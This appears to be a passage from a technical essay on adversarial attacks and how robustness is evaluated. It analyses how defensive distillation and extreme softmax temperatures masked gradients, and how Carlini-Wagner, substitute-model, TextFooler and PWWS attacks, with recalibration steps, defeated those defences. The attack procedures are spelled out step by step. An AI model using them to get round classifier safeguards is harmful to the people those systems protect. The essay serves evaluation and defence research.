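The row for T = 1 is a useful control because it includes the soft labels and the second round of training but uses the same temperature for training and testing. In that row, the attack's success rate fell by 5 points on one dataset and rose by 5 on the other. Distillation alone did very little, and nearly all of the apparent protection came with the mismatch in temperature.

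An experiment with a different kind of soft label fits the same explanation. The designers trained an MNIST network on labels that gave the correct class 0.9 instead of 1 and each wrong class a small fixed value. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the student needs the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other. But these labels also discourage very large logits, so a network trained on them is unlikely to saturate, and an attack would still have a gradient to follow.

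### Signs of saturation in the original paper

The clearest sign is in the gradients. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the gradients available to the attacker:

| Average gradient | No distillation | Distilled at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.001 | 4,763 images | 172 images |
| Below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8 images | 7,908 images |

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" treats the drop in gradient size, by a factor of 10³⁰ or more, as evidence of a smoother model. But its experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, in which an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ is either zero or close to underflow, so the attack had almost no usable gradient for most of the test set.

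The paper's confidence figures support the same conclusion. The designers averaged the student's confidence over the CIFAR-10 test images, counting each wrong answer as zero, so the average could not exceed the student's accuracy. This average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Dividing the latter by the accuracy at T = 20, 81.39%, gives a mean confidence of 99.6% on correct predictions, compared with about 89% at T = 1. The designers presented the increase as a benefit.

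They also reported that, on MNIST, the average share of pixels an attacker had to change rose from 1.55% without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20. JSMA stopped at a limit of 14.29%, and at T = 20 it failed in almost 99% of attempts. An average so close to the limit suggests that failed attempts were counted as 14.29%. If so, the average mostly reflects the limit, and a higher limit would have raised it.

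The attack's success rate on MNIST stopped falling above about T = 20. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the probabilities were already almost even and could not get any softer. They cited the CIFAR-10 network's average top probability, which was 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. Those figures look as if the logits stayed the same while T rose. A top logit about 7.6 above nine equal competitors would give a probability of 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.12 at T = 40. After training at T = 20, that lead would have grown to about 150, enough for every probability but one to underflow at T = 1. The success rate may have stopped falling because the attack had already lost its gradient on nearly every image.

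The paper argued that defensive distillation would not start an arms race because existing attacks were close to optimal against any model. It added that even if an attacker knew about the defence, "it is not clear how he could exploit this". It acknowledged that other attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, might still work.

### Attacking through a substitute

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote, tested that possibility and named the problem gradient masking. The attacker sees only the class that the target network predicts. They send the target synthetic images, use its predictions as labels to train a substitute network, and run FGSM on the substitute.

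The targets were MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when it used the distilled network's own gradients, but adversarial images made on the substitute network fooled the distilled network at all three temperatures. When a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails, that is a warning sign of gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* explains that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training points, while the undistilled substitute still has gradients that the attacker can use.

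*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) nevertheless reported that the defence also stopped FGSM. With ε = 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 88.03% of the 10,000 test images, but a network distilled at T = 100 on less than 1.5%. The note covers only attacks that use the distilled network's own gradients, so it reports a second attack that fails but doesn't address the result obtained with the substitute network.

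### Restoring the gradient

The same month, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that JSMA could break the defence with a few changes. They first worked out why JSMA had failed. The defence's designers told them that the tests on distilled networks had used the softmax probabilities, whereas the original attack had used the logits. The distilled network's logits were far larger (482 against 5.8 by the measure given earlier), so those probabilities were saturated and their derivatives vanished.

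JSMA's scoring rule makes this worse. When it uses probabilities, which add up to 1, any gain for the target class is an equal loss for the other classes combined, so β = −α and the score −αβ equals α². The score rounds to zero once the target class is roughly 52 behind in logits, about half the usual gap, as with the squared gradient entries in an ℓ₂ attack.

The original version of JSMA, which uses the logits, avoids the vanishing derivatives but also fails. Carlini and Wagner point out that it gives all changes in the logits equal importance. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 makes almost no difference to the prediction, but JSMA may reject a useful pixel because of such a change. They argue that the larger logits of a distilled network make this problem worse.

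That explanation is incomplete. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies α and β by 100 and every score by 10,000, so JSMA on logits still picks the same pixels. The distilled network's logits must also differ from an ordinary network's in their relative sizes or slopes. JSMA's failure on logits shows that a scale-invariant attack can still be too weak to measure robustness.

Carlini and Wagner made three changes:

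- They took the derivatives of softmax(z/T), with T equal to the training temperature.
- They scored pixels by α − β instead of −αβ.
- They chose one pixel at a time, which made the search 768 times as efficient.

The first change restored the gradient. The others slightly improved the results and sped up the attack. At T = 100, the modified JSMA reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It also worked at the other temperatures tested, from 1 upwards.

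Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The distilled network did worse under this attack, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had modified the attack to work on distilled networks. A better comparison uses the attack that suits each network. The original JSMA succeeded on 95.89% of attempts against the designers' undistilled MNIST network, almost the same as the modified attack's 96.4% against the distilled one. The two networks were trained separately, so a small difference in either direction would mean little.

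### Three stronger attacks

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, their second paper of 2016, Carlini and Wagner replaced JSMA altogether. Their ℓ₂ attack uses a margin loss, which skips the softmax. They built two more attacks from the same loss:

- The ℓ₀ attack runs the ℓ₂ attack repeatedly. After each run, it finds the pixel whose change contributed least and fixes it at its original value. It stops when the remaining pixels are too few to fool the network.
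- The ℓ∞ attack penalises only those pixel changes that exceed a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success.

All three succeeded on every image they tried, on ordinary networks and on networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Ratio |
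|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ₀ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 1.19 |
| MNIST, ℓ₂ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₀ (pixels) | 13 | 15 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 1.77 |

Carlini and Wagner then repeated the designers' temperature experiment on MNIST, with training temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell steeply as T rose, as the designers had found. With the ℓ₂ attack, however, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was only −0.05. This is the most direct test of the original claim, because the distance should have grown with T if high temperatures made the network more robust.

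### Fast gradient sign after rescaling

FGSM at first fails on a distilled network because the gradient is zero. Dividing the logits by T should fix the attack, as it fixed JSMA, but Carlini and Wagner wrote that the defence still worked against FGSM after this division and that they could not explain why. They gave no figures, and cited in support a July 2016 note by Papernot and McDaniel that reports only the ordinary attack and does not mention rescaled logits.

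Whatever caused FGSM to fail, its failure does not show that the distilled network was robust at the note's ε of 0.3. The ℓ∞ attack fooled the distilled MNIST network on every image with an average change of 0.18, or 0.25 for the hardest target class. The FGSM images made on a substitute network also fooled distilled networks. Adversarial examples were therefore common within the limit, but the single FGSM step computed from the distilled network's own gradient missed them. The training may have curved the loss surface near the images, so that the best direction at the start is a poor one further out. Running PGD at an attack temperature of 100 would test this, because PGD recomputes its direction after each step.

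### Transfer from an ordinary network

Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network with adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary MNIST network, which required neither the distilled network's gradients nor its outputs. They varied κ, the margin by which their loss requires the target class's logit to exceed every other logit. Between two ordinary networks, transfer succeeded almost every time once κ reached about 20. Transfer to a network distilled at T = 100 reached 100% success only at κ = 40.

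Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) repeated the test in *EAD* and got a lower figure. Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred to a distilled network at most 88% of the time, at κ = 40. Chen and colleagues' own attack adds a penalty on the sum of all the pixel changes, which favours changes to fewer pixels, and it transferred nearly 99% of the time at κ = 50. An iterated form of FGSM, which has no setting like κ, stayed below 2%. When used directly on distilled networks, both Carlini and Wagner's attack and the extended version succeeded on 100% of images at every temperature tried, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10.

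The higher κ needed for distilled networks is weak evidence in the defence's favour. The distilled network's boundaries may lie further from the images, or they may only lie in different places, so that an example needs a wider margin for both networks to misclassify it. A higher κ also requires larger changes to the image, and because these experiments set no common ε, they don't show how many of the transferred examples would fall within a fixed limit on those changes.

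### Was there a small real gain?

The CIFAR-10 figures are the best evidence for the defence. The average ℓ₂ change rose from 0.33 to 0.60 under an attack that saturation does not stop. The correlation of −0.05 comes from MNIST, so it is not a reason to dismiss this increase.

Since every attack overestimates the true distance, the rise could simply mean that the search had become harder. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, makes that less likely because it searches in a very different way, using only the predicted class. It starts from random noise that the network puts in a wrong class. It then takes small random steps that bring the image closer to the original, and keeps a step only if the class is still wrong.

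The score in this experiment was the median squared ℓ₂ distance per pixel value. On MNIST it was 0.0036 for an ordinary network and 0.0042 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the ordinary network and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the distilled one. Brendel and colleagues call the figures "fairly similar" and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. After taking square roots to get distances, the distilled network's median is 8% higher on MNIST and 52% higher on CIFAR-10. Two unrelated attacks thus showed almost no change on MNIST and a clear increase on CIFAR-10.

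The distilled CIFAR-10 network was therefore probably somewhat harder to fool, but it is much less clear that temperature was the reason. Brendel and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's training code, so the two results are not fully independent, and neither paper compares CIFAR-10 networks distilled at different temperatures. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network also overfitted badly, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on others. Soft labels could have reduced that overfitting at any temperature. Separating the two explanations would require training several students at T = 1 and several at T = 100, then attacking them all with the margin loss.

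The gain was also too small to be much use. When Carlini and Wagner chose the easiest wrong class for each CIFAR-10 image, the average ℓ₂ change was 0.17 on the ordinary network and 0.36 on the distilled one. These averages count images that the network already got wrong as zero. Accuracy was near 80%, so the average for correctly classified images is about 0.45 on the distilled network, still within the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench later adopted for this dataset.

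Attackers who see only the deployed network's probabilities have a harder task. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) replaced the logits in the margin loss with the logarithms of the probabilities. This fails when the small probabilities round to zero, as most do in a network distilled at T = 100. Attackers can then use a substitute network or the Boundary Attack instead.

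### The revised method

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted both lines of criticism in *Extending Defensive Distillation*. They wrote that their original defence destroyed the gradients that attacks needed "instead of reducing the model's error". Their new version keeps the two rounds of training but replaces the high temperature with T = 1 for both networks throughout.

In place of soft probabilities, the teacher passes on a measure of its own uncertainty. Dropout is a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, normally only during training. Papernot and McDaniel leave it on while the teacher labels the training images, run each image through the teacher 20 times, and compute the variance σ(x) of the logits across the runs. The student has one extra class, for outliers. Its training labels are

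- correct class: 1 − 0.9 · σ(x)/σ_max
- outlier class: 0.9 · σ(x)/σ_max
- every other class: 0

where σ_max is the largest variance in the training set. An image with half the maximum variance gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The student should then learn to put unfamiliar inputs, including adversarial ones, in the outlier class.

On MNIST, the student classified 97.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and rejected fewer than 1% as outliers. The undefended network misclassified between 90.8% and 96.0% of adversarial images, depending on the attack. The student handled a large fraction of the FGSM-style and JSMA images correctly when the ℓ₂ change was below 4. A gap remained against a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack for κ between 2 and 2.5.

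The evaluation included a proper check for gradient masking. Papernot and McDaniel attacked the student directly and also transferred examples from two kinds of substitute model, one undefended and one trained with the new method. The error rates were comparable in all cases, whereas the original defence had failed badly against examples transferred from a substitute.

There are still two reasons for caution. An attack that only raises the loss may push an image into the outlier class, where it counts as detected, so an adaptive attacker would have to avoid that class. The training loss also contains a penalty on the logits with a constant of 40. As printed, this penalty varies only when a wrong class leads by more than 40, which is probably a misprint. If the penalty was meant to push the correct class's lead towards 40, the student's logit gaps could exceed 17, where 32-bit cross-entropy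 starts to lose part of its gradient. A histogram of the gaps would show whether they do, but the paper does not include one.

Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and it covers only MNIST. Five years later, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still described the revision as an attempt to get around gradient masking. Even if the revised method adds robustness, that would not support the original claim about temperature, because the revised method trains and runs both networks at T = 1.

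## Worked case: text classifiers with extreme confidence

Defensive distillation defeated attacks that follow gradients, but many attacks on text classifiers never compute a gradient. They change a few words, check the probabilities the classifier returns, and keep the changes that help. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that an extreme temperature also weakens these attacks. A standard attack reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy to 17.82% at an ordinary temperature and to 54.35% at a very low one, although the classifier predicts the same class for every text at both temperatures.

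### How word-substitution attacks search

Text attacks replace whole words or letters, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount the way they can change a pixel's brightness. Rules meant to preserve the text's meaning take the place of the limit ε.

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the correct class's probability falls. This drop is the word's importance.
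2. Sort the words by importance and remove common ones such as "the".
3. For the most important word left, collect up to 50 synonyms. Discard any that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the sentence too much, as measured by a separate language model.
4. Query the classifier with each remaining synonym in place. If any of them changes the predicted class, choose the one that best preserves the meaning and stop.
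5. Otherwise, keep the synonym that gives the correct class the lowest probability, but only if that is lower than before. Then move on to the next word.

On movie reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language network, from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words, or about three per review. Most successful attacks therefore depended on several swaps, and TextFooler chose the early ones only because they slightly lowered a probability.

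Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, proposed a similar attack, PWWS. For each word i, it finds the synonym that lowers the correct class's probability most, and calls that drop ΔPᵢ. It also measures the word's saliency Sᵢ, which is the drop when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. It then replaces words in descending order of

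Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ

until the predicted class changes. This softmax runs over the words of the text instead of the classes, and has no temperature of its own.

Both attacks are available in TextAttack, an open-source library that Raina and colleagues used for their experiments. The library applies a softmax to a classifier's outputs before it scores an edit, so the scores depend on the classifier's temperature.

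### One network at three temperatures

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a network similar to BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short movie reviews labelled positive or negative. They then ran it at three temperatures (ordinary, very low and very high) without changing its weights.

They used four attacks with the library's default settings. Besides TextFooler and PWWS, these were BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, and DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters. Raina and colleagues describe DeepWordBug as a white-box attack, but Ren and colleagues class it as black-box. The table shows average accuracy over repeated training runs:

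| | Ordinary T | Very low T | Very high T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, unaltered reviews | 97.08% | 99.98% | 50.00007% |
| Accuracy without attack | 88.96% | 88.96% | 88.96% |
| Accuracy under BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.21% |
| Accuracy under TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 20.98% |
| Accuracy under PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 25.17% |
| Accuracy under DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 32.18% |

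Any altered review that fools the network at one temperature fools it at all three. True robust accuracy under TextFooler's rules is therefore at most 17.82% for every copy, and the extra 37 points at low T come entirely from the attack failing to find such reviews. These figures alone would make lowering T look better than real defences. Under PWWS, for example, adversarial training with PGD left 26.70% accuracy, less than half the low-temperature copy's accuracy.

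The same pattern appeared in two related networks. Under TextFooler, lowering T raised accuracy from 17.01% to 53.63% for RoBERTa and from 21.01% to 45.84% for BERT. On AG News, which has four classes of news article, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 31.63% to 84.79% at low T and to 59.17% at high T. The effect was much smaller on tweets labelled with one of six emotions, where accuracy rose from 5.77% to 16.62% at low T and to 6.78% at high T.

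### Why the probabilities stop guiding the search

Raina and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow range of the model's confidence. If nearly every text gets a confidence close to 100%, or close to 50%, an edit hardly changes the probability and the attack receives a very noisy signal. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, suggests that the rounding of 32-bit numbers is a more specific cause.

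With two classes, the correct class's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where d is the logit gap. As with two-class confidence thresholds, T cannot change how these probabilities rank, so the edit that leaves the smaller gap always leaves the smaller probability.

TextFooler uses the probabilities only to rank words, to rank synonyms and to check whether the best synonym lowers p. If deleting a word changes the predicted class, the attack adds the wrong class's gain in probability to that word's importance, but with two classes such words already rank highest, so the order doesn't change. In exact arithmetic, TextFooler would therefore make the same swaps at every temperature, however narrow the range of confidence.

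Rounding removes this guarantee. The table shows a review with a logit gap of 4 and three possible edits. The last column gives the probability's distance above one half in 32-bit steps of 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

| | Logit gap | p at T = 1 | p at T = 0.1 | Steps above ½ at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.9820 | 1 | 17 |
| Edit A | 3.9 | 0.9802 | 1 | 16 |
| Edit B | 3.8 | 0.9781 | 1 | 16 |
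| Edit C | 3.0 | 0.9526 | 1 | 13 |

At T = 0.1 the scaled gaps run from 30 to 40. The computed probability is exactly 1 when the gap is above about 17, so edits that leave it above that level don't change the probability, and TextFooler rejects them. The attack can still succeed if a single swap changes the predicted class or brings the gap below about 17. The 54.35% accuracy at low T therefore probably comes mostly from reviews that no single swap can flip, plus a few on which the ordinary attack also fails.

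At T = 1,000,000 the attack can no longer distinguish edits A and B, but it can still rank edit C above them. The high-temperature copy in the experiment similarly allowed a crude ranking of edits, which is much better than none. Its mean confidence of 50.00007% is 7 × 10⁻⁷ above one half, or about 12 steps. A review with a logit gap of 4 has this confidence at a T of about 1.4 million, where an edit must change the gap by roughly a third of a unit to move the probability by one step.

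The contrast between the two copies is the best reason to favor rounding over the paper's explanation. The low-temperature copy's mean confidence was 99.98% on unaltered reviews and 99.95% on adversarial ones, a difference of 0.03 points. For the high-temperature copy, the difference was only 0.00003 points. If a narrow range of confidence were enough to stop the search, the high-temperature copy should have looked far more robust. But its accuracy under TextFooler was only 20.98%, close to the ordinary model's 17.82%.

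In an appendix, Raina and colleagues compared how the attacks rank words at ordinary and low temperatures. The average Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. They interpreted this as evidence of noisy gradients. For TextFooler on a two-class task, however, exact arithmetic would give a correlation of 1, so the low figure also supports the rounding explanation. When many words have the same score, TextAttack still sorts them, but the resulting order does not reflect which words matter.

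The PWWS figure is harder to interpret because temperature can change the order in which PWWS replaces words, even in exact arithmetic, though it cannot change which synonym lowers the probability most. A word with a saliency of 0.5 gets 1.65 times the weight of one with a saliency of 0. At very low T most saliencies are zero, so the weights become equal.

With more than two classes, T can also change TextFooler's ranking without rounding, because it changes how much each wrong class counts, as it does in PGD. The results on AG News and the tweets may therefore reflect both this effect and rounding.

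When the probabilities for different edits round to the same value, an evaluator can still separate the edits by ranking them by logit gap. On a two-class task, this removes the rounding problem without changing the temperature. Ranking by the wrong class's probability also works up to a scaled gap of about 104, where that probability underflows to zero.

### Overconfidence from gradient normalisation

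A designer can produce the same illusion by accident. Adversarial training usually updates a network using one adversarial example per input. Latorre and colleagues argued in 2023 that this can make the network less robust to other adversarial examples of the same input. Their method, Danskin's descent direction, combines the gradients from several adversarial examples of an input. Raina and colleagues adapted it to text as DDi-AT, which uses PGD to alter the vectors that represent words inside the network.

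Under the PWWS attack, DDi-AT appeared to triple robust accuracy, from 20.42% to 61.07%. Its mean confidence on unaltered reviews was 99.97%, almost the same as the low-temperature copy's. After the attackers recalibrated their own copy of the model, robust accuracy fell to 23.08%. The remaining gain of less than 3 points could be due to chance, since the standard deviation across training runs was 1.96 points.

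Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the method's gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to length 1 before every update. Mean confidence was 96.98% without it and 97.16% when they instead used the more common gradient clipping, which shortens only very long gradients.

Normalisation had the same effect in training without adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy under PWWS, where "calibrated" means that the attacker first corrected the temperature in their own copy:

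| Training method | As deployed | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.42% | 20.46% |
| Ordinary, normalised | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| PGD adversarial training | 26.70% | 26.74% |
| PGD adversarial training, normalised | 64.45% | 25.20% |
| DDi-AT, normalised | 61.07% | 23.08% |

Calibration barely changed the figures for networks trained without normalisation, so it does not make every model look weaker. The 6-point gain from ordinary PGD training remained after calibration.

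For ASCC, another adversarial training method, the calibrated figures with and without normalisation are identical to two decimal places under all four attacks. Separately trained networks are very unlikely to match this closely, so these figures are best left out of the comparison.

Raina and colleagues do not explain why normalisation makes a network overconfident. A likely reason is that gradients normally shrink as the network fits its training data, so batches it already classifies well have little influence on the weights. Normalisation gives those batches the same influence as difficult ones, and the easiest way to reduce their loss further is to make the logits larger.

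The illusion can also lead designers to choose the wrong settings. Raina and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps used to make each training example in DDi-AT, with three examples per input:

| PGD steps in training | PWWS, as deployed | PWWS, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| 5 | 55.53% | 31.08% |
| 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% |

A designer who looked only at the middle column would choose three steps, which is the least robust version after calibration. With five or seven steps, about 11 points of the gain over ordinary training remain after calibration. The uncalibrated results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points at five steps.

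### Fitting the temperature to clean text

The simpler of the paper's two remedies is ordinary calibration, carried out by the attacker:

1. Find the T with the lowest cross-entropy on labelled, unaltered validation texts. Raina and colleagues used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps.
2. Divide the logits by this T in the attacker's copy and run the attack on that copy.
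3. Test the altered texts on the original model.

For the low-temperature copy, this completely removed the illusion of robustness under TextFooler, where accuracy fell from 54.35% to 17.82%, the same as the baseline. Under PWWS, accuracy fell from 59.29% to 20.45%.

Calibration failed on the high-temperature copy. Accuracy went from 20.98% to 21.89% under TextFooler and from 25.17% to 27.58% under PWWS. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right T is harder to find by gradient descent here because it must lie between 0 and 1, whereas for an overconfident model it can be any number above 1.

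Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would leave T at its starting value near 1 because the gradient there is too small. The copy's logits have already been divided by more than a million, so a typical gap is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the right T is of a similar size. Near T = 1, the loss is almost flat, with a slope of about 10⁻⁶. Each step would therefore be about 10⁻⁸, which is too small to change a 32-bit number near 1.

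The reported confidence fits this account. Calibration should have raised it from 50.00007% to near 89%, the model's accuracy, but lowered it to 50.00004%, so the fitted T was above 1.

An overconfident model misclassifies about one review in nine with extreme confidence. The large loss on those reviews falls steeply as T rises, so the model does not have this problem.

An attacker can avoid gradient descent by setting T to the median logit gap, the centre of the temperature sweep described earlier. This method needs no labels. For the high-temperature copy, it gives a T of about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

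Raina and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits a more general linear adjustment to the logits. It was unstable, and for the high-temperature copy it raised measured accuracy to between 70% and 75%. Unlike a single temperature, Platt scaling can change the predicted class, so a text that fools the adjusted copy may not fool the original.

### Searching for the most damaging temperature

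The second remedy chooses T by the result that matters to the attacker, the accuracy left after an attack. The published code does this in four stages:

1. Run DeepWordBug on the validation set with T = 1 and again with T = 10.
2. If accuracy is lower at T = 10, search between 1 and 1,000,000. Otherwise search between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.
3. Narrow the range with Brent's method, which finds the minimum of a function without needing its gradient, for at most ten rounds. Each trial temperature requires another attack on the validation set.
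4. Use the best T for all the attacks on the test set.

Brent's method suits a function with a single minimum. Raina and colleagues found that accuracy under attack had roughly this shape, high at both extremes of temperature and lowest in between.

This search worked on the high-temperature copy, where calibration had failed. Accuracy fell to 17.82% under TextFooler, 20.86% under PWWS and 21.98% under DeepWordBug, all close to the baseline. On the low-temperature copy and DDi-AT, the search did about as well as calibration.

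The search probably did not need to restore ordinary confidence. Brent's method often narrows a range by a fixed proportion, and ten such rounds would take T from 0.5 to about 0.004, still far above 3 × 10⁻⁶. At T = 0.004, mean confidence would be only about 50.02%, but the probabilities would lie some 3,000 steps above one half instead of 12. That resolution should be fine enough to rank almost any edit.

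Calibration needs only the logits of unaltered texts, while the search repeats a whole attack many times. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend calibration as the minimum in every robustness evaluation. They add that the search is easier for the operator of an online model to detect, because it sends many similar queries.

Both remedies require the attacker to have the logits. If an online model returns only 32-bit probabilities, rounding has already removed the differences between edits, and changing the temperature afterwards cannot recover them.

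### Why transferred texts recovered less

An attacker could instead find adversarial texts for an ordinary model and try them on the overconfident one. For the low-temperature copy of the baseline, this must work perfectly, because the two models make identical predictions. Raina and colleagues tested the harder case, using texts made for the baseline to attack DDi-AT:

| Attack | Direct | Transferred from baseline | Direct, calibrated |
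|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 39.18% | 48.91% | 31.80% |
| TextFooler | 56.54% | 52.47% | 18.36% |
| PWWS | 61.07% | 50.00% | 23.08% |
| DeepWordBug | 66.73% | 48.53% | 22.89% |

Under PWWS, transfer lowered accuracy by 11 points, and calibration lowered it by 38 points. Under BAE, the transferred texts were less effective than attacking the uncalibrated model directly.

When these attacks stop may explain the difference. TextFooler and PWWS stop as soon as the predicted class changes. If several swaps would change it, TextFooler chooses the one that best preserves the meaning, even if another would give the wrong class a higher probability. The resulting text may be only just across the baseline's decision boundary. DDi-AT is trained separately and has a different boundary, so it classifies many of these texts correctly.

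Carlini and Wagner had the same problem with images and solved it by requiring a larger margin κ. A text attacker could similarly keep swapping words until the baseline is confidently wrong, though each extra swap makes it harder to preserve the meaning.

### Encoder models, default attacks and later work

Raina and colleagues tested only encoder models like BERT, which read a whole text and output a class. They left open how far the effect extends to classifiers built from large generative models. The rounding argument does not depend on a network's design, so if an attack ranks edits by probability, any classifier with extreme enough confidence should show the effect.

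The attacks also ran with their default settings, and TextAttack sets no query limit by default, so they are unlikely to have failed by running out of queries. However, TextFooler and PWWS are greedy and never undo a swap, so a wider search could find adversarial texts that both miss. The calibrated figures are therefore still upper bounds on true robustness. Raina and colleagues did not test attacks that rank edits by logit gap, or gradient-based word attacks with a margin loss.

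Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, extended the work to a benchmark of defences on six datasets, including the same movie reviews. One defence, training at T = 10, raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on those reviews from 9.94% to 47.84%, a far larger gain than any adversarial training method in the comparison achieved. Wang and Lin credit high-temperature training with countering the illusion of robustness.

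However, they ran their attacks with the default settings and do not report recalibrating first, so the large logits produced by training at high T could have caused the same illusion. The network that Raina and colleagues trained at T = 200 kept 56.62% accuracy under TextFooler before calibration but only 26.83% after.

Wang and Lin also count the queries an attack needs, and treat a higher number as a sign of robustness. For BGE-M3, a newer encoder, training at T = 10 raised TextFooler's average query count on a set of movie-review sentences from 91 to 163. But the count would also rise if the attack could no longer identify which words matter.

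Their own variant of the defence sets T to 10 plus half the entropy of the model's probabilities. With two classes the entropy is at most 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. This variant scored 49.44% on the movie reviews, 1.6 points more than a constant T of 10. Such a small change in temperature probably explains little of that difference. Repeating the benchmark's attacks on calibrated copies would show how much of either gain is real.

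## Judging gains from training at high temperature

The training temperature can change which inputs are adversarial, so training at a high T might make a classifier more robust even without adversarial training. Two groups of researchers report that it does. One group tested image classifiers and ran its attacks at T = 1, where oversized logits are most likely to make attacks fail. The other tested text classifiers and recalibrated them before attacking.

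### Image classifiers attacked at T = 1

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained two kinds of network at temperatures from 0.1 to 100. They trained ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, from scratch. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and had already learned from ImageNet. They attacked both with 20 steps of PGD and with an attack they call C&W, after Carlini and Wagner, under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10:

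| Training T | ResNet50, no attack | ResNet50, PGD | ResNet50, C&W | Transformer, no attack | Transformer, PGD | Transformer, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05% | 0% | 27.79% | 98.45% | 0% | 26.13% |
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% | 98.29% | 0% | 31.69% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% | 98.06% | 89.07% | 31.89% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% | 98.23% | 97.10% | 38.21% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% | 98.07% | 97.87% | 38.26% |

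At T = 100, the ResNet50's accuracy fell by less than one point under PGD but dropped to 37.32% under C&W. Both attacks obey the same perturbation limit, so the true robust accuracy is at most 37.32%, and PGD overestimated it by about 57 points or more. The best network that Mądry and colleagues produced by adversarial training kept 46% accuracy at that limit. If the PGD result were accurate, ordinary training would have doubled that figure with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

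### Why PGD stopped working

Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at T = 1 leaves the gradients "not attenuated", so the results reflect each network's true sensitivity. But as with defensive distillation, logits learned at T = 100 are so large that they saturate the softmax when the attack uses T = 1.

The point at which PGD failed fits this account. Suppose an ordinary network has a typical logit gap g. If training brings the scaled logits to a similar size at every T, the gap after training at temperature T should be about Tg. In 32-bit arithmetic, the whole gradient underflows once the gap passes about 104. The ResNet50's accuracy under PGD jumped between T = 10 and T = 30, which puts g between about 3.5 and 10.4. Those gaps correspond to confidences between 97% and 99.997%, which are normal for a network with 95% accuracy.

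The transformer's jump came earlier, between T = 1 and T = 10. For underflow to explain this, its ordinary gap would have to exceed 10.4 on about nine images in ten, though a smaller gap would be enough if the gradient underflowed sooner on its way back to the pixels. A network with 98% accuracy may well be that confident.

Over the temperature range where the ResNet50's result under PGD rose by 90 points, its result under C&W rose by less than 4. If the adversarial examples had moved out of reach, both results should have risen substantially.

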